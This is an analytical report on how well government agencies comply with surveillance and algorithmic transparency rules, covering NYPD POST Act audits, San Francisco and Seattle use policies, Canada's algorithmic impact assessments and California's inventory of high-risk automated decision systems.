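The inspector general could not check whether the groups made sense because the list of technologies the NYPD shared did not describe what each one could do. One robot, Digidog, had capabilities that potentially overlapped with several groups, so it was unclear which policy governed it.

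The report made 15 recommendations, including issuing a separate policy for each technology, naming the outside agencies that receive data, and periodically auditing facial recognition. The NYPD rejected 14 of them, according to the Daily Dot, a news site. It was considering the other, which was to issue a press release when it published a new policy for comment.

### Five new tools in 2023

The inspector general's second report covered five technologies that the NYPD introduced in 2023. The NYPD grouped them under existing policies by publishing addenda instead of writing new policies. It published five addenda on 11 April 2023, the day the mayor and police commissioner announced three of the tools at a press conference, and two more that December.

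The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) assesses each tool separately.

| Tool | What it does | What the NYPD filed | The inspector general's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digidog | A remotely operated robot | Nothing new; the NYPD relied on its policy for "situational awareness cameras" | Needed its own policy from 2021 |
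| Knightscope K5 | An autonomous security robot | Addenda to the camera policy | An addendum was appropriate, but it lacked health and safety information |
| StarChase | Attaches GPS trackers to moving vehicles | An addendum to the GPS policy | Appropriate, but it lacked StarChase's special rules, health and safety information, and the types of data outsiders could receive |
| IDEMIA app | Collects and compares fingerprints with a phone | Addenda to the policies on fingerprint scanners and portable devices | Appropriate, but too little on data retention and access |
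| Augmented reality app | Displays police data about a place when a phone camera points at it | An addendum to the portable device policy | Appropriate, but too little on data retention and access |

The NYPD filed the right type of document for four of the five tools (80%), but none of the five had a document with everything the act required. Counting only addenda would not have revealed the second result. Under the NYPD's reading of the act, the older policy already covered Digidog, which would have put the filing rate at 100%.

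The NYPD tested an earlier version of Digidog in a pilot program until April 2021, when it retired the robot after a public backlash. It bought two newer ones for use in 2023. The rules for the robot were in the department's camera policy, so a resident worried about police robots would have had to guess where to look. The inspector general found that even if the camera policy had been the right place for the robot, the new models had enhancements that called for an addendum.

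The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, complained in June 2023 that the tools announced that April were new and needed their own policies, with a chance for the public to comment. The inspector general agreed about Digidog but accepted addenda for the other tools. The 2024 report allowed one policy to cover several technologies if they were substantially similar in capability and use and the policy named each one, an exception absent from the corresponding 2022 recommendation. The inspector general had thus accepted part of the NYPD's position, although the department's existing groups often did not meet the new standard either.

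The inspector general made seven more recommendations, including that the NYPD describe how it monitors whether officers use each technology as its policy states. The inspector general acknowledged that the act did not require this description. That is a considerable gap in a law that also calls for annual audits of conduct.

### Drones and the gang database

In the third report, in December 2024, the inspector general compared a policy with practice much more directly. The NYPD had increased its use of drones without following its own supervision protocol or chain of command, the inspector general found, according to amNewYork. Under the public policy, one unit, the Technical Assistance Response Unit, operated the drones, but other units were flying them too.

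The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations in a letter of 20 March. Its replies show that the policy had to be updated to reflect that personnel outside the unit operated drones, supervised flights and kept the data. The policy also needed to describe who approved flights, list all the fleet's capabilities, and specify that every operator must have a federal pilot certificate. The NYPD agreed to add to the policy any potentially disparate impact from using the drones, although it had rejected a similar recommendation for all its technologies after the 2022 report.

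All ten of these fixes were changes to the document. When practice differs from a published policy, an agency can change what its officers do or rewrite the policy to match, and the NYPD promised to rewrite the policy. This makes the policy more accurate, and residents can now object to the wider use of drones. But the original policy said that a single specialized unit flew the drones, and this had not stopped other units from flying them. If police usually respond to conduct failures by amending the policy, repeated audits could show steadily better compliance while doing little to restrain them.

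The inspector general found similar problems with the NYPD's database of alleged gang members in October 2025. According to the NYC Department of Investigation's annual report of April 2026, the NYPD needed to define more clearly how it activates, renews and deactivates entries. It also needed to explain what evidence justifies adding someone and name the outside bodies it could share information with. The inspector general made 13 new recommendations, including quarterly internal audits, and the NYPD accepted them.

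These replies differed sharply from those in 2022. The NYPD accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations that the inspector general issued on all subjects in 2024, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's annual report of April 2025. Seventeen of the 24 came from the two POST Act reports, ten from the one on drones and seven from the May report. The NYPD accepted all ten on drones and, since it accepted all but three overall, at least four of the seven from May.

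It isn't clear why the NYPD became more cooperative. The later recommendations were mostly narrower, and adding a sentence about flight logs is easier than writing dozens of new policies. The department may also have expected the City Council to force some of the changes. Accepting a recommendation doesn't mean carrying it out, however. The October 2025 report assessed eight recommendations about the gang database that the NYPD had already accepted, and found that the policy still needed revision.

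### Local Law 56 and the reissued policies

In April 2025, the City Council passed several bills on police surveillance. Biometric Update's *Oversight measures passed to monitor NYPD surveillance tech expansion* describes them as a response to longstanding concerns about secrecy. Two of the laws, Local Laws 54 and 56, made several of the rejected recommendations from 2022 legally required.

| Recommendation in 2022, which the NYPD rejected | What the 2025 laws require |
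|---|---|
| A separate policy for each technology | A separate policy for each technology with a distinct function |
| The name of each outside agency that can receive data | The names of outside bodies with access |
| An internal record of each time the NYPD shares surveillance data | An internal record of many such occasions |
| Vendors' data access and retention terms, for the inspector general | These terms from recent contracts, for the Department of Investigation |

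The inspector general could not make the NYPD follow the recommendations, but the reports gave the council a detailed list of changes. The comparison does not prove that the council worked from the list, since advocates had already asked for some of the same changes. Groups that helped draft the original act had told the inspector general that they expected the policies to include vendors and the people with access to data.

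The NYPD reissued policies on 4 February 2026, around the deadline in Local Law 56. Its *Facial Recognition* (2026) and *Digital Cameras* (2026) both state that the department revised them to comply with the new law. Its *Iris Recognition* (2026) names Idemia as the manufacturer of the cameras that photograph arrestees' eyes, which is the type of detail the council wanted.

These documents are good evidence that the NYPD filed policies and some evidence that the content of those policies improved. A journalist can use a manufacturer's name to look up what a product can do and compare that with the policy, but not to determine whether the NYPD has a policy for every distinct technology. Checking that would require a full list of the tools and their functions, which the inspector general asked for in 2022.

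### Facial recognition, November 2026

The inspector general's next report examined facial recognition, which raised the question of conduct more sharply than drones had. The NYPD treats a match as a lead that does not by itself justify an arrest. Its policy is to compare probe images with a gallery of arrest and parole photos, and officers need permission from top officials to search elsewhere.

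In an August 2025 letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) asked the inspector general to investigate whether the police were breaking these rules and to include the results in the next annual audit. It alleged that the Special Activities Unit in the NYPD's Intelligence Division had produced a match after the authorized Facial Identification Section found none. This raised the question of which photos the unit had searched. In a press release about the letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) also alleged that the unit had failed to document its searches properly and that the city's fire department had run searches for the NYPD that police policy would have prohibited.

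The letter described the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025, after police used facial recognition while investigating a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. The suspect was reportedly about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. After the search, a witness picked his photo from an array. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed. An NYPD spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2025) that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology. That could be true of this arrest, because a witness also identified Williams. But the software had helped put his photo in the array, so the two pieces of evidence were not independent.

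Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber had already acknowledged in general terms, at a council hearing in February 2025, that the police department had not always followed its surveillance policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

The inspector general published the new report on 17 November 2026. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The commissioner of investigation, Nadia Shihata, said there was room to strengthen "transparency and control" of the technology. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report. Legal Aid said the findings confirmed its concerns.

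CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, or roughly 70 a day. Another unit made nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection to search outside photo collections. The NYPD's rules require a second team member to review each match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives, but about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches lacked the required supervisor's review. These figures deserve some caution because the post relies on a news report about the audit.

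The headline number of 8,700 searches without a review is meaningless because it applies one unit's failure rate to another unit's searches. It is about a third of the 26,000 analyses from the Facial Identification Section, but the missing reviews were in the Intelligence Division. If the Intelligence Division ran 900 searches, for example, about 300 would have lacked a review. The published share is still serious, because the review is supposed to catch a false match before a detective acts on it. It does not show how many matches were wrong, or whether any unreviewed search led to an arrest.

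The finding also makes the NYPD's 2022 rejection of two oversight recommendations look worse. The inspector general had recommended periodic internal audits of the Facial Identification Section and written rules on how staff may alter probe images, and the NYPD rejected both, according to the Daily Dot. An audit of that section might not have caught the missing reviews in the Intelligence Division, but if the NYPD had regularly audited its searches, it would have had a better chance of noticing that some units were skipping reviews.

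### Why advocates call the same record a violation

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a campaign group and one of the NYPD's main critics, welcomed an earlier annual report from the inspector general, saying it found that the NYPD "breaks surveillance law". The inspector general had used the phrase "largely complied" about much the same record. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over what the act requires and what counts as compliance.

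The inspector general and advocates come closest to agreeing about grouping, the NYPD's practice of covering several technologies with one policy. Suppose the NYPD's 36 original policies covered 60 distinct technologies. Under the NYPD's interpretation, it had published every required policy. If each technology needed its own policy, it had published at most 36 of 60, or 60%. The inspector general considered the NYPD's interpretation contrary to the intent of the POST Act, but treated grouping as a gap in otherwise good compliance. Advocates consider it a violation of the law's central requirement, because a technology without its own policy never goes through public comment.

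Whether a policy's content complies with the act is a matter of degree. The inspector general credited the NYPD with including some information under each of the ten headings. An advocate could reasonably object that a section on outside access falls short if it omits the safeguards, which the act specifically mentions. The inspector general noted that omission in the license plate policy but still found that the policy largely complied.

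S.T.O.P. also pointed out that the NYPD was rejecting more than 93% of the inspector general's recommendations "for how to fully comply" with the act. That figure is correct (14 of 15), but it does not measure how much of the law the NYPD had broken, because the inspector general made several of the recommendations to improve transparency beyond the legal minimum. For instance, the act did not require a press release. It required the NYPD to address the disparate impact of each use policy, not of the technology itself, though the NYPD went further in five of its 36 policies.

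Disputes about police conduct are different. The act mainly requires the NYPD to publish policies, and it requires the inspector general to report violations of them. An officer who skips a supervisor's review breaks the NYPD's policy, but it is less clear that the department has then broken the act. This could explain how the 2026 report found both substantial compliance and serious gaps in oversight. The inspector general made the same distinction in 2022, when Legal Aid submitted a document arguing that the NYPD had violated the act. The office used the document as background because it did not allege a violation of any specific use policy.

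The advocates' argument about grouping seems the strongest, since the official auditor mostly agreed with their reading. But the council later rewrote the provision, which suggests that the original text was less clear than the advocates had hoped. Their broader claim, that the policies were too vague to inform anyone, is also well supported, although much of that vagueness is due to how little the act required.

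### San Francisco's counts

San Francisco's law is stricter because the Board of Supervisors must approve each use policy. The city's Controller, who serves as its auditor, reviewed the system in 2021 and again in October 2025. The later audit found 53 approved use policies and 31 older tools that still lacked one, including 22 police tools.

Adding the two numbers doesn't show that 53 of 84 tools, or 63%, had a policy, because the first is a count of policies and the second is a count of tools. One policy may cover several products, and neither count includes tools that the city doesn't know about. The invented cases below show how much this matters.

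| Assumption | Calculation | Share of tools with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy covers one tool, and the list is complete | 53 of 84 | 63% |
| Each policy covers two tools, and the list is complete | 106 of 137 | 77% |
| Each policy covers one tool, but the list omits 30 tools without a policy | 53 of 114 | 46% |

Even the correct share would not be a compliance rate, because the ordinance makes an allowance for tools that departments already had in 2019, so a missing policy does not necessarily mean that a department broke the law. But six years later, elected officials had still not approved the rules for those 31 tools, and the missing policies have led to lawsuits.

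The ordinance's exemptions further complicate the count, as does the extra year the police have had for new tools since 2024. A police tool bought in early 2025 could therefore have been in daily use without an approved policy at the time of the audit and still not be one of the 31 older tools.

The police accounted for 71% of the older tools without a policy. This could mean that the police were more reluctant than other departments, that their policies were more controversial and took longer to negotiate, or simply that they own most of the city's surveillance technology. If they had 71% of all the older tools, the share of their tools without a policy would be the same as for the other departments combined.

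The auditors also looked at 12 annual reports, in which departments describe how they used an approved technology. All 12 were on time, but some contained almost no information. The 12 were a convenience sample, not a random one, so the results cannot be generalized to the other reports.

Even a random sample of 12 reports could have missed many late ones. If there were 53 reports, one for each approved policy, and 10 were late, a random sample of 12 would contain no late reports about 6% of the time. The auditors could have used a random sample to rule out widespread lateness, but not a late rate of nearly one in five. With a convenience sample, they could not rule out even widespread lateness, because reports that are easy to find may also come from the best-organized departments.

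A convenience sample can show that a problem exists, but auditors would need a random sample to estimate how common it is. A few nearly empty reports, no matter how auditors chose them, are enough to prove that a department can file on time and tell the public very little, and that the city's process does not always prevent this.

San Francisco's procedure may contribute to its backlog. Every covered tool goes through the same steps, so reviewing a minor tool can take staff time away from a more intrusive one. San Jose uses a risk-based review, meant to match scrutiny to potential harm. This should help a small staff deal with the most sensitive tools first, but only if someone judges the risk correctly at the start. As with Canada's self-scored assessments, a tool whose risk is underestimated would get a less demanding review.

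San Francisco's half-yearly counts of tools without a policy are one way to check its progress. A fall from 31 would be encouraging, but the city would also need to publish why each tool left the list. The Board may have approved the tool's policy, the department may have stopped using it, or someone may have decided that the ordinance did not cover it.

### Seattle's longer documents

A more demanding law, like Seattle's, might have given New York's auditors more information. The inspector general's 2022 report compared the NYPD's policy on license plate readers with the Seattle Police Department's 353-page surveillance impact report on the same technology. The Seattle report covers when and how often the readers operate, who decides how to deploy them, what training officers need, and which specific outside bodies can access the data.

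An auditor can test each of these statements. For example, if the document lists the outside bodies that may receive plate data, a transfer to anyone else is a possible violation. The NYPD's policy allowed sharing with agencies and contractors it did not name, so the same transfer would have been much harder to challenge.

Few residents will read 353 pages about license plate readers, so the document may do worse than a short policy on the usability part of the content test. A detailed document also has more statements that can go out of date, as the NYPD's description of its drone unit did. A city could publish a short summary for residents alongside the full report for auditors and journalists.

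Of the jurisdictions the inspector general reviewed, only New York required neither community input nor a legislative decision on which surveillance technologies the police could use and under what rules. Officials outside the police in Seattle and San Francisco can ask for missing information before a policy takes effect, while New York's inspector general usually raised the same questions after the police had begun using the tool.

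## Close reading of published algorithmic impact assessments

New York's auditors struggled to test police policies that had much of their wording in common. Canada's algorithmic impact assessments should be easier to judge, because every covered department answers the same scored questions and must publish the result. Departments with higher scores must take more precautions.

### From answers to duties

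A department fills in the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to publish the second version as the final result. That version need not show whether the system's impact level dropped during development.

The risk questions cover six areas, and their points add up to the raw impact score. A system's data accounts for up to 55 of the 169 points, and its likely effects on people, the economy and the environment account for another 52. The algorithm accounts for only 15, so a simple sorting rule that uses sensitive personal data could outscore a sophisticated model that uses none. Departments can separately earn up to 10 mitigation points for consulting others and up to 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

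Each of the four levels has its own duties. The table lists some of the main ones from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive. The 2025 amendments may have changed some of them.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of how the system works | Same as Level III |
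| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upward, the department must also have at least one qualified expert review the system, and must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into production. It must also analyze how the system could affect people differently depending on their gender and other characteristics.

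### What one mitigation point can change

A system with 93 risk points has a raw score of 55%, which is Level III. Under the current rule, the department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to qualify for the 15% deduction.

| Mitigation points | Share of the maximum | Risk score after any deduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79% | 93 points, or 55% | III |
| 62 | 81% | 79 points, or 47% | II |
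| 77 | 100% | 79 points, or 47% | II |

The wording could also mean a deduction of 15 percentage points. That would bring the system down to 40%, which is still Level II.

The 62nd mitigation point lowers this department's system from Level III to Level II, and the next 15 points have no further effect. Any system with roughly 85 to 99 risk points can drop a level in the same way. The department could reach 62 points without consulting anyone, because the measures other than consultation are worth 67.

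The rule rewards departments for taking precautions, presumably by design. But because departments score themselves, it also rewards them for overstating their precautions. A department that overstates them enough no longer needs its deputy head's approval, which might have exposed the overstatement. The Secretariat does tell departments to be ready to supply evidence on request. Its rule that unknown answers get the lowest score is also sensible for mitigation questions, because it denies the department credit.

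None of this shows that departments manipulate their scores. A published result can include the raw score, the mitigation score and the score after any deduction, so readers can identify systems whose impact level depended on the deduction.

A few points can change a tool's impact level even when no deduction applies. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool gives it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and places it at Level I. The department may have used an older questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says had a maximum of 126 risk points. If so, the tool scored 24%, and two or three more risk points would have moved it to Level II.

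*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as looking for claims that recalculation would not change. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, which is a useful safeguard. At Level I, however, the department did not have to tell claimants about the tool, and people who don't know about it have less reason to ask.

### The visa triage assessment

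In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read one assessment much more closely. It covers the immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications from overseas. The system groups applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application.

The department placed the system at Level II overall and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It reasoned that the system only sorts applications, automates only favorable findings and follows immigration law. This argument is fair for refusals but weaker for delays, because applications that the system does not find eligible need more of an officer's time, and the assessment gives little detail about how sorting affects processing.

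The assessment also gives little information about which facts the system uses or how it defines complexity. The department reports bias testing, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of the supporting documents are not public. These measures can earn mitigation points, so readers cannot check much of the evidence for the mitigation score.

The lack of detail is partly due to the questionnaire. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, according to Das and colleagues. That count matches the current version, but the department first published this assessment in January 2022, so it probably used an earlier one. Closed questions make systems easier to compare, but a "yes" to a question about bias testing doesn't show what the department tested or found.

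The peer review, by the federal government's National Research Council, describes the model in more detail. It explains that the model is a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple tests, and how the department handled the relatively small number of refusals in its data. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

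However, the review mainly covered modeling methods, so it provides little check on the department's rating of the effects on rights. Departments also choose their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration to see how applicants understood the process. About 5% were in groups specifically about visitor visas. In these, applicants traded guesses about how much money to show, how long they would wait and whether a US visa would help. One described a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and was refused a transit visa for insufficient finances.

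The Reddit posts are good evidence that these applicants lacked a usable explanation, but weaker evidence against the assessment, because Reddit users are not a representative sample and only officers refuse applications. Even an excellent description of the sorting system would not have told the traveler why an officer considered C$1,500 too little.

### Selbst's argument about self-assessment

Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains that regulators can hardly avoid relying on self-assessment because an assessment depends on the expertise and cooperation of the people who build the system. This gives developers discretion, and in a company the desire to limit liability and make a profit will influence how they use it. Selbst therefore expects assessments to struggle, at least at first, to make developers consider social harms early enough to change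 a design. He doubts that private outside assessors would fully solve the problem, since they would depend on the companies for business.

He responds to this pessimism by arguing that assessments have a second purpose: leaving a record that policymakers can learn from. Even a partial record can be useful, so this purpose does not require full compliance. He argues that, over time, the practice could also contribute to a culture of accountability that needs less enforcement.

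Selbst wrote about private companies and explicitly left public agencies for a separate discussion. Government departments do not seek profits, but they want to clear backlogs and avoid embarrassment, so his worry about incentives probably applies to them too. His reply to that worry is harder to transfer to Canada because it depends on documents that contain something to learn from. Selbst treats open-ended questions as an important part of an impact assessment, and Canada's form has few.

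The visa case partly supports his reply. Outsiders learned what type of model the department used and why it rejected the alternatives, but they learned the most from the peer review. A Level I system needs no peer review, so its public record may consist almost entirely of the department's own answers to closed questions.

### How the Treasury Board checks compliance

Selbst also notes doubts about how often Canadian departments complete the assessment when they should. He cites a 2021 newspaper report that the privacy commissioner believed National Defence had skirted federal rules in its use of AI.

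Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's own account is much more favorable. In *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, the department reported that nobody had found it or its employees in breach of the directive. It also reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's latest Management Accountability Framework report. This is weak evidence of compliance unless someone independently compared the department's systems with its assessments, and the reply mentions no such comparison.

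The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy reviews suggest that it saw problems. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of assessments' release among the "Challenges & Risks". In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. Neither document establishes how many assessments were missing or late, but the goal of verifying compliance suggests that the government was not already doing so thoroughly.

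The Secretariat proposed that departments submit a summary of how each system meets the directive's requirements, approved by a senior official, before the system goes into production. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. It also proposed telling peer reviewers to examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system, which could fill the gap in the visa review. Under another proposal, departments could no longer publish a system's specifications in an academic journal as a substitute for a review, because journal publication was unlikely to cover the ethical questions broadly enough.

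The government seems to have adopted at least part of this plan. The current page about the tool mentions approval of updated assessments and a second reporting duty, which has the same number as the proposed summary. The 2023 text of the directive contained neither. The department would still write the summary itself, although a named official would be answerable for it.

### How many assessments departments have published

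Records on Canada's Open Government Portal and the immigration department's reply together identify 20 assessments with release dates between August 2021 and November 2025.

| Year | Immigration department | Other departments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

All 20 assessments come from eight departments. Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have two each, and the public health agency, the border agency, the Treasury Board Secretariat, the procurement department and the employment department have one each. The employment insurance tool and an air cargo screening program also have assessments, but their release dates are unknown.

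The tally is incomplete. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18 published assessments in April 2024, but only 13 of the 20 in the table date from before then, so at least five early ones are missing. Adding the seven later assessments to the 18 gives at least 25 by November 2025, if departments withdrew none. Because of the missing assessments, the table may overstate the spread to other departments in 2024.

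Levels are known for only eight of the assessments. The immigration department rated all seven systems it reported in 2023 as Level II, and the employment insurance tool was Level I. The identical ratings could reflect similar systems, since several sort or approve applications. Readers would need the raw scores to see whether the mitigation deduction kept any of the seven out of Level III.

Judging whether departments published on time requires the date each system went into production as well as the assessment's release date. The visa triage system, for example, grew out of pilot projects that began in 2018, but the department published the assessment in January 2022. This could have been lawful, because the directive covers older systems only after a significant modification.

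### Comparing the assessments with two registers

The number of assessments looks very small next to two lists of government AI. The first is the Tracking Automated Government register. According to Toronto Metropolitan University (2024), Joanna Redden and four other researchers at the Starling Centre developed it. Redden spent two years compiling it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024, it listed 303 tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies, so the 18 assessments equaled about 6% of the number of federal tools.

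Canada's federal government launched its AI register on 28 November 2025 to inform Canadians about "where and how AI is being used" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das and colleagues coded all 409 entries from 42 organizations. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% were in development. The minimum of 25 assessments equals 6% of all entries, or 16% of the roughly 160 systems in production.

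These percentages are not compliance rates. Three of the seven systems in the immigration department's reply do not use AI, so they count toward the number of assessments but may not belong in an AI register. Many registered systems do not need an assessment. When CTV News asked about the gap in 2024, the Treasury Board said that many federal uses of AI had no direct impact on individuals or businesses.

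Readers can use the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope to apply the exclusions to particular tools from the two registers and the visa study.

| Tool | Why it may need no assessment |
|---|---|
| Revenue agency's system for detecting suspicious transactions | The agency's founding statute excludes it from the directive |
| Navy's experimental voice assistant for ships | The armed forces are not a department under the relevant act |
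| Fisheries department's detection of marine mammals in images | It makes no decision about a person or business |
| Legal research software in a pilot | Research alone does not affect anyone's legal rights |
| Chinook, which summarizes visa applications for officers | The immigration department has used it since 2018 |

Other entries are more likely to fall within the directive's scope. The border agency's SSAName3 searches for similar names across several datasets to flag high-risk travelers and goods. The guide lists fuzzy matching of information for an officer as an example of an activity within scope. SSAName3 also draws on 28 collections of personal information, the most of any system in the federal register. The agency may still have a lawful reason not to publish an assessment, depending on when it acquired the system and whether it counts as a national security system. Even for national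 security systems, the government advises departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. Some of these still belong in the comparison, because an internal tool can affect the public through the official who uses it. For instance, the employment department has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire foreign workers. This resembles the guide's example of a summary that helps an officer decide eligibility, so the system would probably need an assessment once in production, unless an exclusion applied.

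The federal register is also not an independent check on the published assessments, because the Government of Canada assembled it partly from them. The other sources were access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and existing government lists. A tool that appeared in none of these sources could be missing from the register.

Scassa recommends in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that entries link to any published assessment or at least indicate that one exists. The government could add a field for whether the directive applies and, if not, which exclusion the department relies on. Readers could then distinguish missing assessments from assessments that were not required, and challenge a department's reasons for claiming an exclusion.

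The immigration department has defended Chinook as an Excel-based program that uses no AI and makes no decisions, according to the visa study by Das and colleagues. Neither point would exempt it, because the directive covers software without AI and tools that only assist an officer. Chinook's age is a better reason for exemption, but the directive would still apply if the department had significantly upgraded the tool's analytical functions or started using it for a new group of applicants after April 2020. An outsider would need the department's internal records of changes to the tool to find out.

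## Tools found through contracts, records requests and reporting

Journalists, defense lawyers and campaign groups sometimes learn of algorithmic tools from purchase orders, court files, leaked emails and answers to public records requests, and then check whether the agency disclosed them. This can prove that a particular tool is missing from an official list, but it can't show what share of tools are missing, because investigators look where they expect to find something.

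### What a trace can prove

To show that an agency failed to disclose a tool as required, an investigator first needs evidence of the tool that the agency did not create for the disclosure. The investigator then has to establish that the agency was using the tool during the period the disclosure covers, and check that no exemption in the rule applies. Different types of evidence leave different points unproven.

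| Trace | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or purchase order | The agency paid for the tool | Whether anyone used it, and with which features |
| Leaked email or internal form | Staff planned to use the tool or had instructions to | How often they used it |
| Police report or court file | Someone used the tool in one case | Whether the case was typical |
| A vendor's or partner's publicity | The partner claims that the agency used the tool | Whether the claim is exaggerated |
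| The agency's own announcement | The agency acknowledges the tool | Whether the rule covers it |

Suppose an agency must disclose 100 tools and has disclosed 80. A reporter follows tips about ten tools and finds that six are undisclosed. The reporter's omission rate of 60% is three times the true rate of 20%. The six omissions do show that coverage is at most 80 of 86, or 93%, but true coverage is 80%.

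Investigators can also miss the most secret tools, because tips come from people who have seen a tool in use. If only three analysts know about a tool, investigators may never get a tip about it.

Researchers were using records requests before most disclosure mandates existed. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 requests to agencies in 23 US states about six predictive programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the algorithm was developed. Brauneis and Goodman blamed poor record keeping, agencies that had not insisted on disclosure when they bought the tools, and contractors that claimed trade secrets. Their requests concerned programs they already knew about, so the results are better evidence of what agencies will release on request than of which tools they omit from public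 lists.

Mapping a whole city takes far more work. Reporters at The Lens, a New Orleans news site, spent a year obtaining and reviewing thousands of city documents for *Neighborhoods Watched*, and they described the result as a snapshot. Joanna Redden's register of Canadian government tools took two years. The closest current successor is an inventory of automated decision systems at California state and local agencies, which the nonprofit news site CalMatters is compiling. The state's official inventory leaves out local governments and the courts, so the two lists will overlap only partly.

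### California's nil return

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, develops, buys or proposes, and to report to the legislature every year. The law covers a system if it produces a simple output, such as a score, that helps officials make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. It names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples.

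According to the first report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies (97%) replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters (2025) identified two agencies whose replies looked wrong. The corrections department scored most prisoners on their risk of reoffending, using tools that included COMPAS, a commercial assessment. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, paused 1.1 million claims in late 2020 after fraud-scoring software from Thomson Reuters flagged them. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

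The evidence about unemployment claims was weaker, because it was four years old and the survey covered the past year. The department refused to say whether it still used the software, saying the information could help criminals. CalMatters also noted that legislative staff had estimated the cost of assessing similar systems at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that the state had some. But those estimates were for a different bill and may have included future systems.

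Jonathan Porat, chief technology officer of the California Department of Technology, replied that his department knew only what agencies reported to it, and that each agency had to interpret the law for itself. On its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the department tells agencies that need help interpreting it to contact their own lawyers.

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), instead lists six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued experiment. Three of the six belong to the corrections department, including COMPAS. Two are California State University tools that flag possible cheating, and the sixth is the Thomson Reuters software.

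The corrections department's earlier reply most likely breached its duty to report, whether or not anyone intended it. The department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), and the law explicitly covers scores and criminal justice. State regulations require the department to use COMPAS and a second tool, the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with the highest score on the second tool cannot join the state's community reentry programs. Anyone who had searched the regulations could have questioned the department's reply that it had nothing to report, without a leak or a records request.

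The unemployment software is closer to a dispute over definitions. The law's six examples do not include unemployment benefits, and the department had to add its own category in 2026. But the list is not exhaustive, and the Department of Technology's questions page describes a tool that recommends approving or denying benefits as high-risk. If that guidance was already available in 2024, a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to defend. Whether the department breached the law that year also depends on whether it was still using the software.

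The 2026 entry undermines the employment department's earlier reason for withholding information. It names the product, states that the software sorts claims into high, medium and low risk, and lists the personal data involved, including criminal records and mobile device locations. The department evidently decided that it could publish this much without helping fraudsters.

The Department of Technology attributed the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies, according to CalMatters. But the department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could remove entries, and six agencies withdrew seven of the 15 systems submitted. It is less clear how the interviews could have found a system at an agency that reported none. Press coverage may have helped lengthen the list, since both agencies that CalMatters had singled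 out appeared on the new one.

Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. Two of the seven systems support traffic research and another is a cybersecurity product. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from its short explanation. The department considered the processes mere compilations of data, which the law exempts. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven decisions.

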